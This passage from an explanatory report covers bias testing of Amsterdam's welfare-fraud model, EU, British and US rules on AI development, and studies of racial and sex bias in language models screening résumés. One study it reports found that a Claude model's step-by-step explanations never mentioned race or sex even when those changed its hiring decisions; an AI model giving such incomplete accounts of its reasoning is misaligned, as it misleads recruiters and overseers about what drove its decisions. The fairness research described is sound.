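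The main harm in medicine is a missed case, but for a welfare applicant it is a wrongful flag, so reweighting puts a different group at risk than it does in medicine. In the simulations, reweighting made the models flag more people in the group with fewer true cases. In Amsterdam, that would mean flagging more Western applicants, some of them wrongly. The comparison is loose because the simulated models used group membership as an input, while Smart Check didn't use nationality. Ionescu and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that the effects of reweighting are less predictable without that input.

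### The live pilot

The city ran the pilot in the spring and summer of 2023, although its documents and the journalists give different months. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications but couldn't reject anyone. One employee checked whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the decision. The city planned to judge the model by whether it was free of bias and better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors.

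According to the journalists, it failed on both counts. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, though the purpose was to flag fewer, and its flags were about as likely to be right as theirs. The biases had also changed direction:

| | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, 2021–22 applications | Non-Dutch (30% more likely) | Men (14% more likely) |
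| Reweighted model, 2021–22 applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, 2023 pilot | Dutch | Women (22% more likely) |

The city's account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists' account of performance is better documented, because they worked from the pilot's results for each group and published their data and code. The two accounts differ less on bias than they seem to, since Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the city couldn't "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating.

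### Why the direction might have changed

Reweighting can't fully explain the change, because the same reweighted model wrongly flagged men more often on the 2021–22 applications and women more often in the pilot. Something else must have differed between the two tests, or the change was due to chance.

One difference was the share of applications that merited investigation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", but in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose a model flags 80% of the applications that merit investigation and 20% of those that don't. If 500 of 1,000 applications merit investigation, it makes 400 correct flags and 100 wrong ones. If only 100 do, it makes 80 correct flags and 180 wrong ones.

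This probably explains why the model flagged too many people, which Lighthouse Reports notes a higher threshold could easily have fixed. It doesn't explain the reversal. By the earlier calculation, a model with equal false positive shares in the old data could still have had a higher false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants. If it did, the shift would have increased the burden on non-Dutch applicants, not Dutch ones, because the share is close to the rate when few people in either group merit investigation.

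The applicants may also have changed. The model learned from people staff had chosen to investigate, but in the pilot it scored everyone who applied. If, for example, women who applied in 2023 had changed address more often than women in the older data, the model might have flagged more of them without good reason.

Alternatively, the staff who checked the flags may have been biased. A flag counted as wrong only if staff decided that the application didn't merit investigation. If they were more willing to clear Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones with similar paperwork, more of the flags against Dutch applicants would count as mistakes, and the model would look biased against them. The pilot's results can't separate this from a real bias in the model. Caseworkers' own apparent bias against Dutch nationals could have the same cause.

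### What about 1,600 applications can show

The pilot was also small for measuring gaps of this size. Whether a 22% difference could be due to chance depends on how many men and women applied and how often the model was wrong. Suppose there were 800 of each, and the model wrongly flagged about 22% more women than men. If it wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, or 10% and 12.2%, z would be about 1.4, below the usual threshold of 2.0 for statistical significance. If it wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, or 20% and 24.4%, z would be about 2.1, just above the threshold.

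The journalists also compared eight demographic splits, including three by age and two by parenthood. With that many comparisons, at least one may well show a sizeable gap by chance. So the pilot is good evidence that the city hadn't shown the model to be fair, but weaker evidence that the model was biased against women or Dutch nationals in general.

The city said it stopped the project because it couldn't rule out unwanted discrimination "with certainty". No pilot could meet that condition, since any sample leaves some doubt. A more workable approach would be to set the largest acceptable gap in advance and run the pilot long enough to detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between rates of 10% for one sex and 12.2% for the other, the city would need about 3,200 men and 3,200 women. At the pilot's pace, that would take at least a year. De Koning and others on the team asked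 for more time, and he suggested 12 months.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot of the welfare model, and the city council agreed the following April. He later said he would have found it hard to defend an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

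### Did the safeguards work?

Amsterdam's safeguards stopped a flawed system before the city adopted it permanently. The first test revealed a bias that leaving out nationality hadn't prevented, and the pilot revealed problems that the first test had missed. Amsterdam also published enough for outsiders to check its work. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. But Amsterdam's safeguards depended on officials willing to act on bad results, and the pilot still exposed real applicants to wrongful investigations.

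Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, drew the opposite lesson. He thought the city had used every recommended tool on what was "fundamentally a bad idea". He argued that equalising errors by nationality wouldn't protect migrant women, and that correcting for migrant women wouldn't protect those in particular postcodes. Biases against these smaller groups would also be hard to detect, because each subdivision leaves fewer people to count. He also questioned whether a government may judge people by data on how others behaved in the past.

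The pilot doesn't prove him right, because it tested only one model, with a badly set threshold, and a better model might have done better. But even a model with equal error rates wouldn't have answered the Participation Council's main objection, which was that running every applicant's data through an algorithm to find the 3% who commit fraud is disproportionate. Whether the checks are worth the intrusion is a political question, and the city had spent years on the project before elected councillors could debate it.

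After dropping the model, the city went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that many of de Zwart's criticisms apply to caseworkers too. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said the council had always maintained this, but she didn't think it justified automation. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and the distrust that recipients face.

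Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times. In Gemeente Amsterdam's 2024 letter to the city council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink announced a pilot that would add random checks to the ones staff start when something looks suspicious. Random checks would show how often errors occur in each group, including among people neither a caseworker nor a model would have picked. Smart Check's training data couldn't show this because it came only from people staff had already chosen to investigate.

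## Laws that govern how AI is developed: the EU, Britain and the United States

Amsterdam tested its welfare model for bias voluntarily. The EU's AI Act will require similar steps from developers of systems used in welfare, hiring, credit and other sensitive areas. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027 at the earliest. Britain has no comparable law, although its data protection regulator has audited makers of recruitment software. In the United States, the federal government now opposes disparate-impact liability, which gave companies their main legal reason to look for unintended bias. Some states still give companies reasons to test.

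### What the EU will require of developers

The Act's development duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of regulated products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. The others are used for purposes listed in Annex III, including biometrics, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement and border control, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

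Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. An employer or bank that uses someone else's system is a deployer and has fewer duties. A city that builds a model for its own use, as Amsterdam did, is both a provider and a deployer.

*Article 9* of the Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires providers to manage risk throughout a system's life. They must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and test the system before release against measures and thresholds set in advance. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable", but the article sets no numerical limit. It covers only risks that better design or better technical information could reasonably reduce. A developer might therefore treat the objection Amsterdam's Participation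 Council raised, to processing every applicant's data to find a few cases of fraud, as outside the article's scope.

The data rules in the European Commission's *Article 10* come closest to addressing the faults in the earlier cases. A provider must examine where its data came from, how people labelled them, and what it assumes the data "are supposed to measure and represent". It must look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to prevent or reduce them. The data must also sufficiently represent the people and setting the provider intends the system for.

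The article specifically mentions feedback loops, in which a system's results shape its future training data. If a welfare model flags more migrants than other applicants, investigators will find more errors among migrants simply because they check more of them. A model trained on those findings may then flag migrants even more often.

The provider must also keep technical records. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what these must include, such as what the system optimises for, its accuracy for particular groups, the metrics for potentially discriminatory impact and signed test reports. The European Commission's *Article 17* also requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data and changes, with named responsibilities for managers and staff. Banks and other financial institutions can meet most of that duty by following the governance rules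 already in financial law.

After release, the provider has to collect and analyse data on how the system performs. The European Commission's *Article 72* allows deployers to supply this data. Providers of hiring systems would usually depend on them for it, because employers know who applied and whom they hired.

The table matches these duties to faults that a conscientious developer might find by carrying them out.

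| Duty | Question it raises | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Whom could the system harm in ordinary use? | Speech-scoring software fails applicants who stammer |
| Stating what the data measure | Is the target the thing we care about? | A health-care score predicts cost instead of illness |
| Examining data for bias | Who produced the labels, and how? | A welfare model learns from caseworkers' mistaken suspicions |
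| Technical records | Which trade-offs did we accept? | A lender rejects a less discriminatory model to keep a little accuracy |
| Quality management | Who approved this, and on what evidence? | Staff skip the fairness checks that company policy demands, as Massachusetts alleged at Earnest |
| Monitoring after release | Do real applicants resemble the test group? | A hiring model passes the four-fifths rule in testing and fails it in use |

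### Using sensitive data to look for bias

European data protection law generally restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Developers need ethnicity data to compare a system's results by ethnicity. Sex and age are not special categories, so comparing results by sex or age is legally easier.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, added a limited exception in Article 4a. The provider of a high-risk system may use special-category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the special-category data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

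This exception previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. The amendment extends it to deployers and to other AI systems, so an employer could now use it to check the results of software it rents. The exception already applies, before the duties do, so that providers can prepare. But it doesn't oblige deployers or the makers of other systems to look for bias.

Two of the conditions could hinder audits. No other party may access the data, which seems to rule out sharing them with a third-party auditor. Amsterdam got around a similar problem by running the journalists' tests itself. The requirement to delete the data could also make it harder to repeat a test when the model or the applicants change, because the provider may have to collect the data again.

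### Most providers will assess themselves

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, the provider does this itself, without an outside assessor, for hiring, credit scoring, welfare and every other Annex III use except biometrics.

The procedure has three parts, according to the text of Annex VI in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical records to judge whether the AI system complies, and then verifies that its development process and monitoring plan match those records. In practice, this is an internal audit that ends with the provider declaring its own product compliant.

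A maker of biometric software may also assess itself, but only if it fully applies the official technical standards. If those standards don't exist, and the Commission hasn't issued specifications to replace them, the company needs an outside assessor. A hiring vendor doesn't need one in either case. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses later, but it must consider whether there are enough qualified assessors.

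A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't require a new one. This avoids a new assessment for every small update, but the provider has to anticipate in the first assessment how the system might become unfair.

Providers also have some say in whether their systems count as high-risk. A system with an Annex III use is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow preparatory task. The provider makes that judgement, documents it and registers the system in an EU database. New York City's law on hiring tools has a similar weakness, but the EU exemption is narrower because it excludes any system that profiles people, as most software for ranking applicants does. Registration also creates a public record, whereas a New York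 employer that considers its tool exempt needn't tell anyone.

National market surveillance authorities can check a provider's work afterwards by demanding its records, and fines for breaching the main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the amended Act, public bodies that enforce equality law can get the records through those authorities, which must respond without undue delay. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), a guide from Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, explains how to use this power. It lists ambiguous thresholds among the unsolved problems, so an investigator with complete figures may still not know how large a gap between groups is unlawful.

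### The new dates, and the systems that may escape

As of December 2026, none of these development duties applies yet. The amended Act sets two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for Annex III uses, including hiring, credit and welfare
- **2 August 2028** for AI in regulated products under Annex I.

The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only buy time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the postponement leaves those demands largely in place.

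The delay matters more because the duties apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The first sale counts for all later sales of the same model. A hiring vendor could therefore release a product in November 2027 and keep selling it to new employers for years without examining its data for bias under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they haven't changed, so a welfare model like Amsterdam's couldn't keep the exemption indefinitely.

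This rule gives vendors a reason not to look for racial gaps in exempt products. Fixing a gap may require a redesign, and a significant redesign would make all the duties apply at once. Other EU law still bans discrimination in the meantime, including indirect discrimination, which is roughly what Americans call disparate impact.

### The missing standard on bias

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that it has met the requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write these standards. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026.

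Only the standard on quality management, EN 18286, is finished. Its draft failed to win enough support after a public enquiry that closed in January 2026, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the final version in July, and the standard gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. It gives companies a framework for procedures and records, so a company can now show that it has a proper process for managing fairness, even though there is no agreed way to measure fairness yet.

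The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, its scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". That phrase is worrying if it lets the developer decide which bias counts. Suppose a vendor specifies a tool that finds people similar to an employer's current staff, most of whom are men. The tool could favour men and still meet its specification. But the word "includes" leaves room for the standard to cover bias that the developer didn't object to.

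Even a good standard would have to connect two ideas of fairness. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, describes the Act as combining traditional non-discrimination law with fairness concepts from machine learning. European courts ask whether a practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage and whether it is justified, and no fixed ratio settles either question. Engineers, however, need a number to test against. *Standardised bias?* questions how far standards bodies can, or should, settle matters of fundamental rights. Letting each developer choose the number avoids that problem, but a developer could then choose one it already meets.

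### Britain's audits of recruitment tools

Britain has no AI law of this kind, but its Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has examined some developers under data protection law. It audited companies that make AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job applicants, and published the combined results in November 2024 as *AI tools in recruitment*. The companies took part voluntarily. Auditors reviewed the companies' policies and records and interviewed staff about how the tools handled personal data. The audits did not cover generative AI or tools that analyse biometric data, such as emotions in video interviews.

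The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them in full or in part. Many of the companies already monitored their tools for accuracy and bias, but the audits found serious problems:

- Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics.
- Some inferred a candidate's sex or ethnicity from their application, or even from their name alone.
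- Some gathered far more personal data than they needed and kept them indefinitely, to build databases of potential candidates who didn't know about it.
- Some vendors wrongly classed themselves as mere processors of employers' data, which would have left them with less legal responsibility.

A test of outcomes might not reveal the first of these faults, because if only a few recruiters use a filter to exclude women, their searches may barely affect the vendor's overall selection rates. An auditor who looks at the product's features can see the filter at once.

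The finding about names is harder to judge, because a developer may infer ethnicity to check for bias. The ICO considered these guesses too inaccurate to monitor bias effectively, and found that companies often made them without a lawful basis or the candidate's knowledge. It wanted vendors to ask candidates instead. Yet Upstart's monitor and Meta both relied on estimates from surnames and addresses, which can reveal large gaps between groups despite their errors. Asking gives better data, but many people may not answer, as happened at pymetrics. The ICO's objection is strongest where a tool stores a guess about an individual, who may never learn of it or be able to correct it.

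The audits tested compliance with data protection law, not whether the tools selected men and women, or different ethnic groups, at similar rates. The published report doesn't name the companies, so employers can't use it to avoid tools that can filter by protected characteristics. The audited companies also volunteered, so they may be more careful than companies that would have refused.

In June 2025 the ICO announced an AI and biometrics strategy that made automated decisions in recruitment a priority, and promised to examine both how vendors build these tools and how employers use them. Parliament meanwhile gave organisations more freedom to make important decisions about people wholly by automated means, through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, though restrictions remain for special-category data. Organisations must tell people about such decisions and let them contest the result and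 get a human to intervene. These provisions came into force in February 2026.

### The US federal retreat from disparate impact

American federal law has no general equivalent of the EU's development duties. Companies have tested their models mainly because a large unexplained gap could lead to a disparate-impact claim, and the threat of such claims is now much weaker.

In April 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It tells federal agencies to give such cases low priority and to review the ones they already have. Like the Federal Trade Commission, the administration argues that fear of liability pushes companies to make decisions based on race. An employer might, for example, lower a cut-off only for Black applicants. But the monitor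 at Upstart found models that narrowed the gap without using anyone's race.

Several agencies have followed the order:

- **Employment.** The EEOC told its staff to close nearly all pending complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. Workers could still go to court at their own expense. A separate order in January 2025 had already revoked the programme under which the Labor Department checked federal contractors' hiring by race and sex.
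- **Credit.** The regulator of national banks stopped examining them for disparate impact in July 2025. A year later, the federal credit rules dropped the doctrine.
- **Federally funded programmes.** In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers recipients of federal money.

Rejected job applicants can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute. But one applicant rarely has the data to show a pattern. The EEOC can demand an employer's selection records during an investigation, whereas a private plaintiff usually has to file a plausible lawsuit before seeing any. The retreat from enforcement therefore removes a source of evidence as well as a potential penalty. It also removes much of a lender's federal incentive to search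 for a less discriminatory model.

### State rules in Colorado, California and elsewhere

Colorado came closest to the European approach. Its 2024 AI law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Users would also have needed a risk management programme and regular impact assessments. The state postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027.

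The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. It mainly gives people the right to know when an automated system helps make an important decision about them, to have unfavourable decisions explained, to correct their data and to ask for human review. Developers must still give their customers technical information. These rights may help someone who lost a job because of a wrong date in a file, but they are much less useful for finding a racial gap, because each person sees only one decision.

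Colorado's original law had also drawn federal opposition. In December 2025 a second executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The order said Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results.

California encourages employers to test their automated tools for bias but doesn't require it. Under employment regulations in force since October 2025, a court or agency hearing a discrimination claim can consider whether the employer tested its tools, how good and how recent the tests were, what they found and what the employer did about the results. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. These rules create a better incentive than New York City's, which require an employer to publish a bad result but not to respond to it. In California, an employer that finds bias strengthens its defence by correcting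 it and creates evidence against itself by ignoring it. Employers that don't expect to be sued may still decide not to test.

Separate rules from California's privacy regulator have required businesses since January 2026 to assess the privacy risks of certain kinds of data processing, including the use of automated tools for significant decisions. From January 2027, businesses must also notify people about those tools and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected characteristics.

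### Can good records coexist with unfair results?

The main advantage of rules on development is that they apply before a system harms anyone. An auditor who examines outcomes may be unable to measure a fault until hundreds or thousands of people have gone through the system. Development rules also address the causes of unfairness. An auditor could never have learned from selection rates that the health-care score predicted the wrong thing, but a rule requiring developers to state what their data measure would at least have made the developer write down that it was using cost to represent illness.

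But the score's developer could have recorded that choice, cited the industry's own evaluations and passed its own assessment without ever questioning the choice. The duty works only if someone who reads the record knows enough to object and has the authority to stop the release.

Complete records can also make an unfair system look fair. Suppose a vendor decides that a hiring tool must be equally accurate for men and women, then tests it on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with half of each group suitable for the job.

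| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants the tool passes | 400 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Unsuitable applicants the tool passes | 100 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Correct decisions | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% |

The tool meets the vendor's threshold exactly, but it rejects twice as many suitable women as suitable men, and every unsuitable person it passes is a man. The impact ratio for women is 0.60. The EU's rules require the vendor to record some measure of potentially discriminatory impact as well as accuracy, but they don't specify which measure of impact to use. An outside assessor might notice that the impact ratio was missing, but the rules don't require a hiring vendor to use an outside assessor.

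A numerical limit on the impact ratio would flag this tool but, as Meta's settlement showed, it would miss some other problems. Amsterdam's live pilot suggests a more modest remedy. The EU's monitoring duty could serve the same purpose if providers had to report selection and error rates by group and say in advance what result would make them withdraw the system. The Commission has until September 2027, three months before the first duties apply, to publish its guidance and template for monitoring plans.

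## Language models whose fairness depends on the prompt and the user

The EU expects developers to test a system before release against thresholds set in advance. This is practical for a model with one task, such as Amsterdam's welfare model, which scored every application on the same 15 inputs and used the same cut-off. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, attempts almost any task described to it in words. It has a selection rate only once an employer instructs it whom to select, and those instructions may differ between employers.

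A language model's racial bias in hiring decisions can depend on the details in its prompt. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had Mistral Small 24B, a model that anyone can download, decide whom to interview. They gave it the same résumés under names that suggested a Black or a white applicant. With a simple prompt, the interview rates for the two groups differed by about 2 percentage points. When the researchers added a company's name and location, and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap grew to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. Both tests used the same résumés, and both prompts told the model not to discriminate.

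Several things can change the result:

- the task, since a model may judge teachers differently from programmers
- the wording of the request, including whether it asks for a score, a yes or no, or an explanation
- the system instructions, which the company that deploys the model writes and users usually don't see
- facts the product has stored about the user, such as a name mentioned weeks ago
- the language of the conversation
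- tools, such as a web search that turns up an applicant's photograph.

The developer of the model controls few of these factors. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) therefore recommends that companies deploying a model also test it, and disclose how they personalise it and what they know about its users. It asks developers to study how their choices affect fairness later on, and to disclose whom they serve, or at least enough information for outsiders to do that research.

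### Paired tests of models as résumé screeners

Paired tests suit language models well, because an auditor with black-box access can send the same application under as many names as the budget allows. An early study, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024), used real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, obtained through a public records request. It covered the 801 applicants who had submitted both a résumé and recorded answers to interview questions. For each applicant, the researchers gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the answers, and asked it for a summary and a hiring score from 1 to 5. As far as they knew, the district didn't use algorithms to assess applicants.

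The researchers first compared selection rates, and the result depended on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 5, the top score, the model selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants. With a cut-off of 4, it selected white applicants more often, and with a cut-off of 3, the rates were nearly equal. These estimates were imprecise, and they couldn't distinguish bias in the model from differences in the groups' qualifications.

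To separate those explanations, the researchers made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. They changed names, titles and pronouns, and replaced the applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, chosen at random. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then scored the versions. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white ones, though the racial differences were smaller for Mistral's models.

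The researchers ran further checks only on GPT-3.5. The pattern persisted when they reworded the prompt, left out the interview, replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, or told the model to follow the EEOC's guidance on discrimination.

Gaebler and colleagues also found that removing names, pronouns and other obvious clues from the real applications barely changed the impact ratios. A simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex quite accurately from what was left, perhaps from their earlier jobs or their way of speaking. A language model could therefore pass a paired test and still put one group at a disadvantage.

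#### Fourteen models on the same task

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a larger test, which compared 14 models on 6,007 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States. Each model saw 24,024 pairs of invented applicants who were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. For each applicant, the model answered yes or no to whether the employer should phone them.

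The usual z-test doesn't fit this design, because it compares two separate groups of people and here each applicant appears twice. The researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores every pair in which both names got the same answer. Write $b$ for the number of pairs in which only the white name got a yes, and $c$ for the number in which only the Black name did. If race made no difference, $b$ and $c$ would be about equal. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443, so

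$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(953-443-1)^2}{953+443} \approx 186$$

Values above about 3.84 are significant at the usual 5% level. The gap is 2.12 percentage points, which is the difference between 953 and 443 as a share of all pairs. It is larger than the 1.6-point gap Kline, Rose and Walters found when they sent invented applications to human recruiters.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2023 and the only one that favoured white or male names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no significant difference, although two of the nine results are no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The table gives four examples.

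| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 points, for white names | 1.92 points, for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.80 points, for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 points, for Black names | 2.12 points, for women |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Not significant | Not significant |

Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how developers train their models reversed the bias. That is plausible, but they didn't test this explanation, and a single model is weak evidence about a generation of models.

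The net gap also understates how often changing the name changes the answer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, favoured Black names by 3.01 points, the largest racial gap in the study. But it gave the two names different answers in 15% of pairs (3,643), and most of those differences cancelled out. An applicant who is rejected under one name but would be accepted under another is unlucky, even if the averages for the two groups are nearly the same.

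The two studies found opposite biases in GPT-3.5, which favoured women and minority applicants in the Texas test but men and white applicants in the test with job adverts. The teams may have used different versions of the model. They also gave it different tasks. One asked for a score based on a long file, and the other asked for a yes or no based on a short profile. Whatever the reason, an employer couldn't have predicted the direction of the bias from the model's name.

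### Adding realistic details to tests that models had passed

Earlier researchers had reported that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove these differences. Karvonen and Marks found the same with simple prompts. They then tested whether the instruction still worked when the prompt looked more like a real employer's.

The study used 111 real résumés from people in information technology and varied the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman. It tested four anti-bias instructions, one taken from an earlier study, and averaged the results. The instructions ranged from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. The realistic prompts added information about a company, such as Meta or General Motors. Some also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

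With the simple prompts, racial gaps were close to zero for OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Further details made the gap appear, disappear and come back:

| Prompt | Racial gap in interview rates |
|---|---|
| Simple prompt, yes-or-no answer | Close to zero |
| Meta's details added, yes-or-no answer | 6–9 points |
| Meta's details added, model explains its reasoning first | Not measurable |
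| Same, plus an instruction to accept only the top 10% | Gap returns |

For the last row, the researchers used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone when they told it to be selective. Across the models and settings, the average gaps reached 12 points, and under some individual anti-bias instructions they reached 15.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same size after the researchers removed every phrase praising diversity that came from Meta's careers page, so those phrases don't seem to explain them. The researchers don't know why the details have this effect, so an employer can't tell in advance which sentence in a prompt will produce a gap.

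Hiding the applicant's name may not help either. In another test, the researchers left out the names and added a line about membership of a college's alumni network. They used Howard University and Morehouse College, which historically serve Black students, to suggest a Black applicant, and Georgetown and Emory, which have mostly white students, to suggest a white one. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. Because a person's college can indicate more than their race, this test isolates the effect of race less well than one with names.

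The researchers examined 63 résumés on which a version of Claude 4 Sonnet trained to reason step by step had changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed. None of the model's explanations mentioned race or sex, so a recruiter reading them would have seen only ordinary reasons for accepting or rejecting someone.

In American law, a decision that changes when only the applicant's suggested race changes looks like disparate treatment, whichever group benefits. Whether the gap in selection rates would also fail the four-fifths rule depends on how selective the employer is. With an 11-point gap, a model that picks 60% of Black applicants and 49% of white applicants has an impact ratio of 0.82, which passes, but one that picks 20% and 9% has a ratio of 0.45, which fails.

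These tests are artificial. The prompts mostly had no detailed job description, and the researchers compared only Black with white applicants and men with women, so 11 points is not an estimate of what happens at any real employer. The study is much stronger evidence that a good result under one prompt doesn't carry over to another. The stable results for GPT-3.5 in the Texas study don't contradict this, since that team used one model and mostly varied the wording and materials for one job.

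### Correcting the bias inside the model

Because instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the model's internal calculations. A language model converts each piece of text into long lists of numbers called activations. If the activations differ consistently between texts about Black people and texts about white people, the difference between the average activations for the two groups of texts gives a direction that represents race inside the model.

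The researchers found these directions using short invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending. They scaled each direction to a length of one and called it $u$. They then calculated $b$, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along that direction. When the model reads a new résumé with activations $v$, the correction replaces them with

$$v' = v - (\langle v, u \rangle - b)\,u$$

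Here $\langle v, u \rangle$ measures how far $v$ lies along the race direction. If texts about white people average 4 and texts about Black people average 2, the midpoint is 3. Résumés at 4.5 and 1.8 both move to 3. The activations stay the same in other directions. The researchers made this correction for race and sex, at every layer of the model and for every piece of text.

The researchers tested the correction on four open models from Google and Mistral. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and never exceeded 2.5, even with company details and demanding selection rules. The correction also worked when colleges were the clue to race, although the researchers had found the directions using other material. This makes it more likely that the models were reacting to race and not only to the colleges' reputations.

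The side effects were small for most models. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by less than half a percentage point for two models, by 1.1 points for a third and by 3.7 points for the smallest. In settings without bias, the share of applicants the models accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

An employer that uses GPT-4o or Claude can't edit the model's activations, so only the developer could apply this correction to those models. Someone also has to choose which characteristics to neutralise. The researchers didn't look for directions that represent age or disability, for example.

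### How users' names affect ChatGPT's answers

Most conversations with a chatbot don't involve choosing between people, but its answers may still depend on who asks. ChatGPT can remember a user's name from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) describes an internal audit of what the company calls first-person fairness, which tested whether the user's name leads to stereotyped answers.

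The company's researchers compared how ChatGPT answered the same real requests for users with different names. For privacy, they used another model, GPT-4o, to process the conversations and report only overall patterns. GPT-4o compared pairs of answers without being shown which name went with which answer, and rated whether the difference reflected a harmful stereotype. The study covered millions of requests, 66 tasks, six models, two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups.

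GPT-4o flagged harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall. In some subject areas, the rate for older models reached about 1%. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst, and "Write a story" was the request most likely to produce a stereotype. Accuracy didn't vary with the user's name. Some differences were harder to classify as harmful, such as more female main characters in stories for users with female names.

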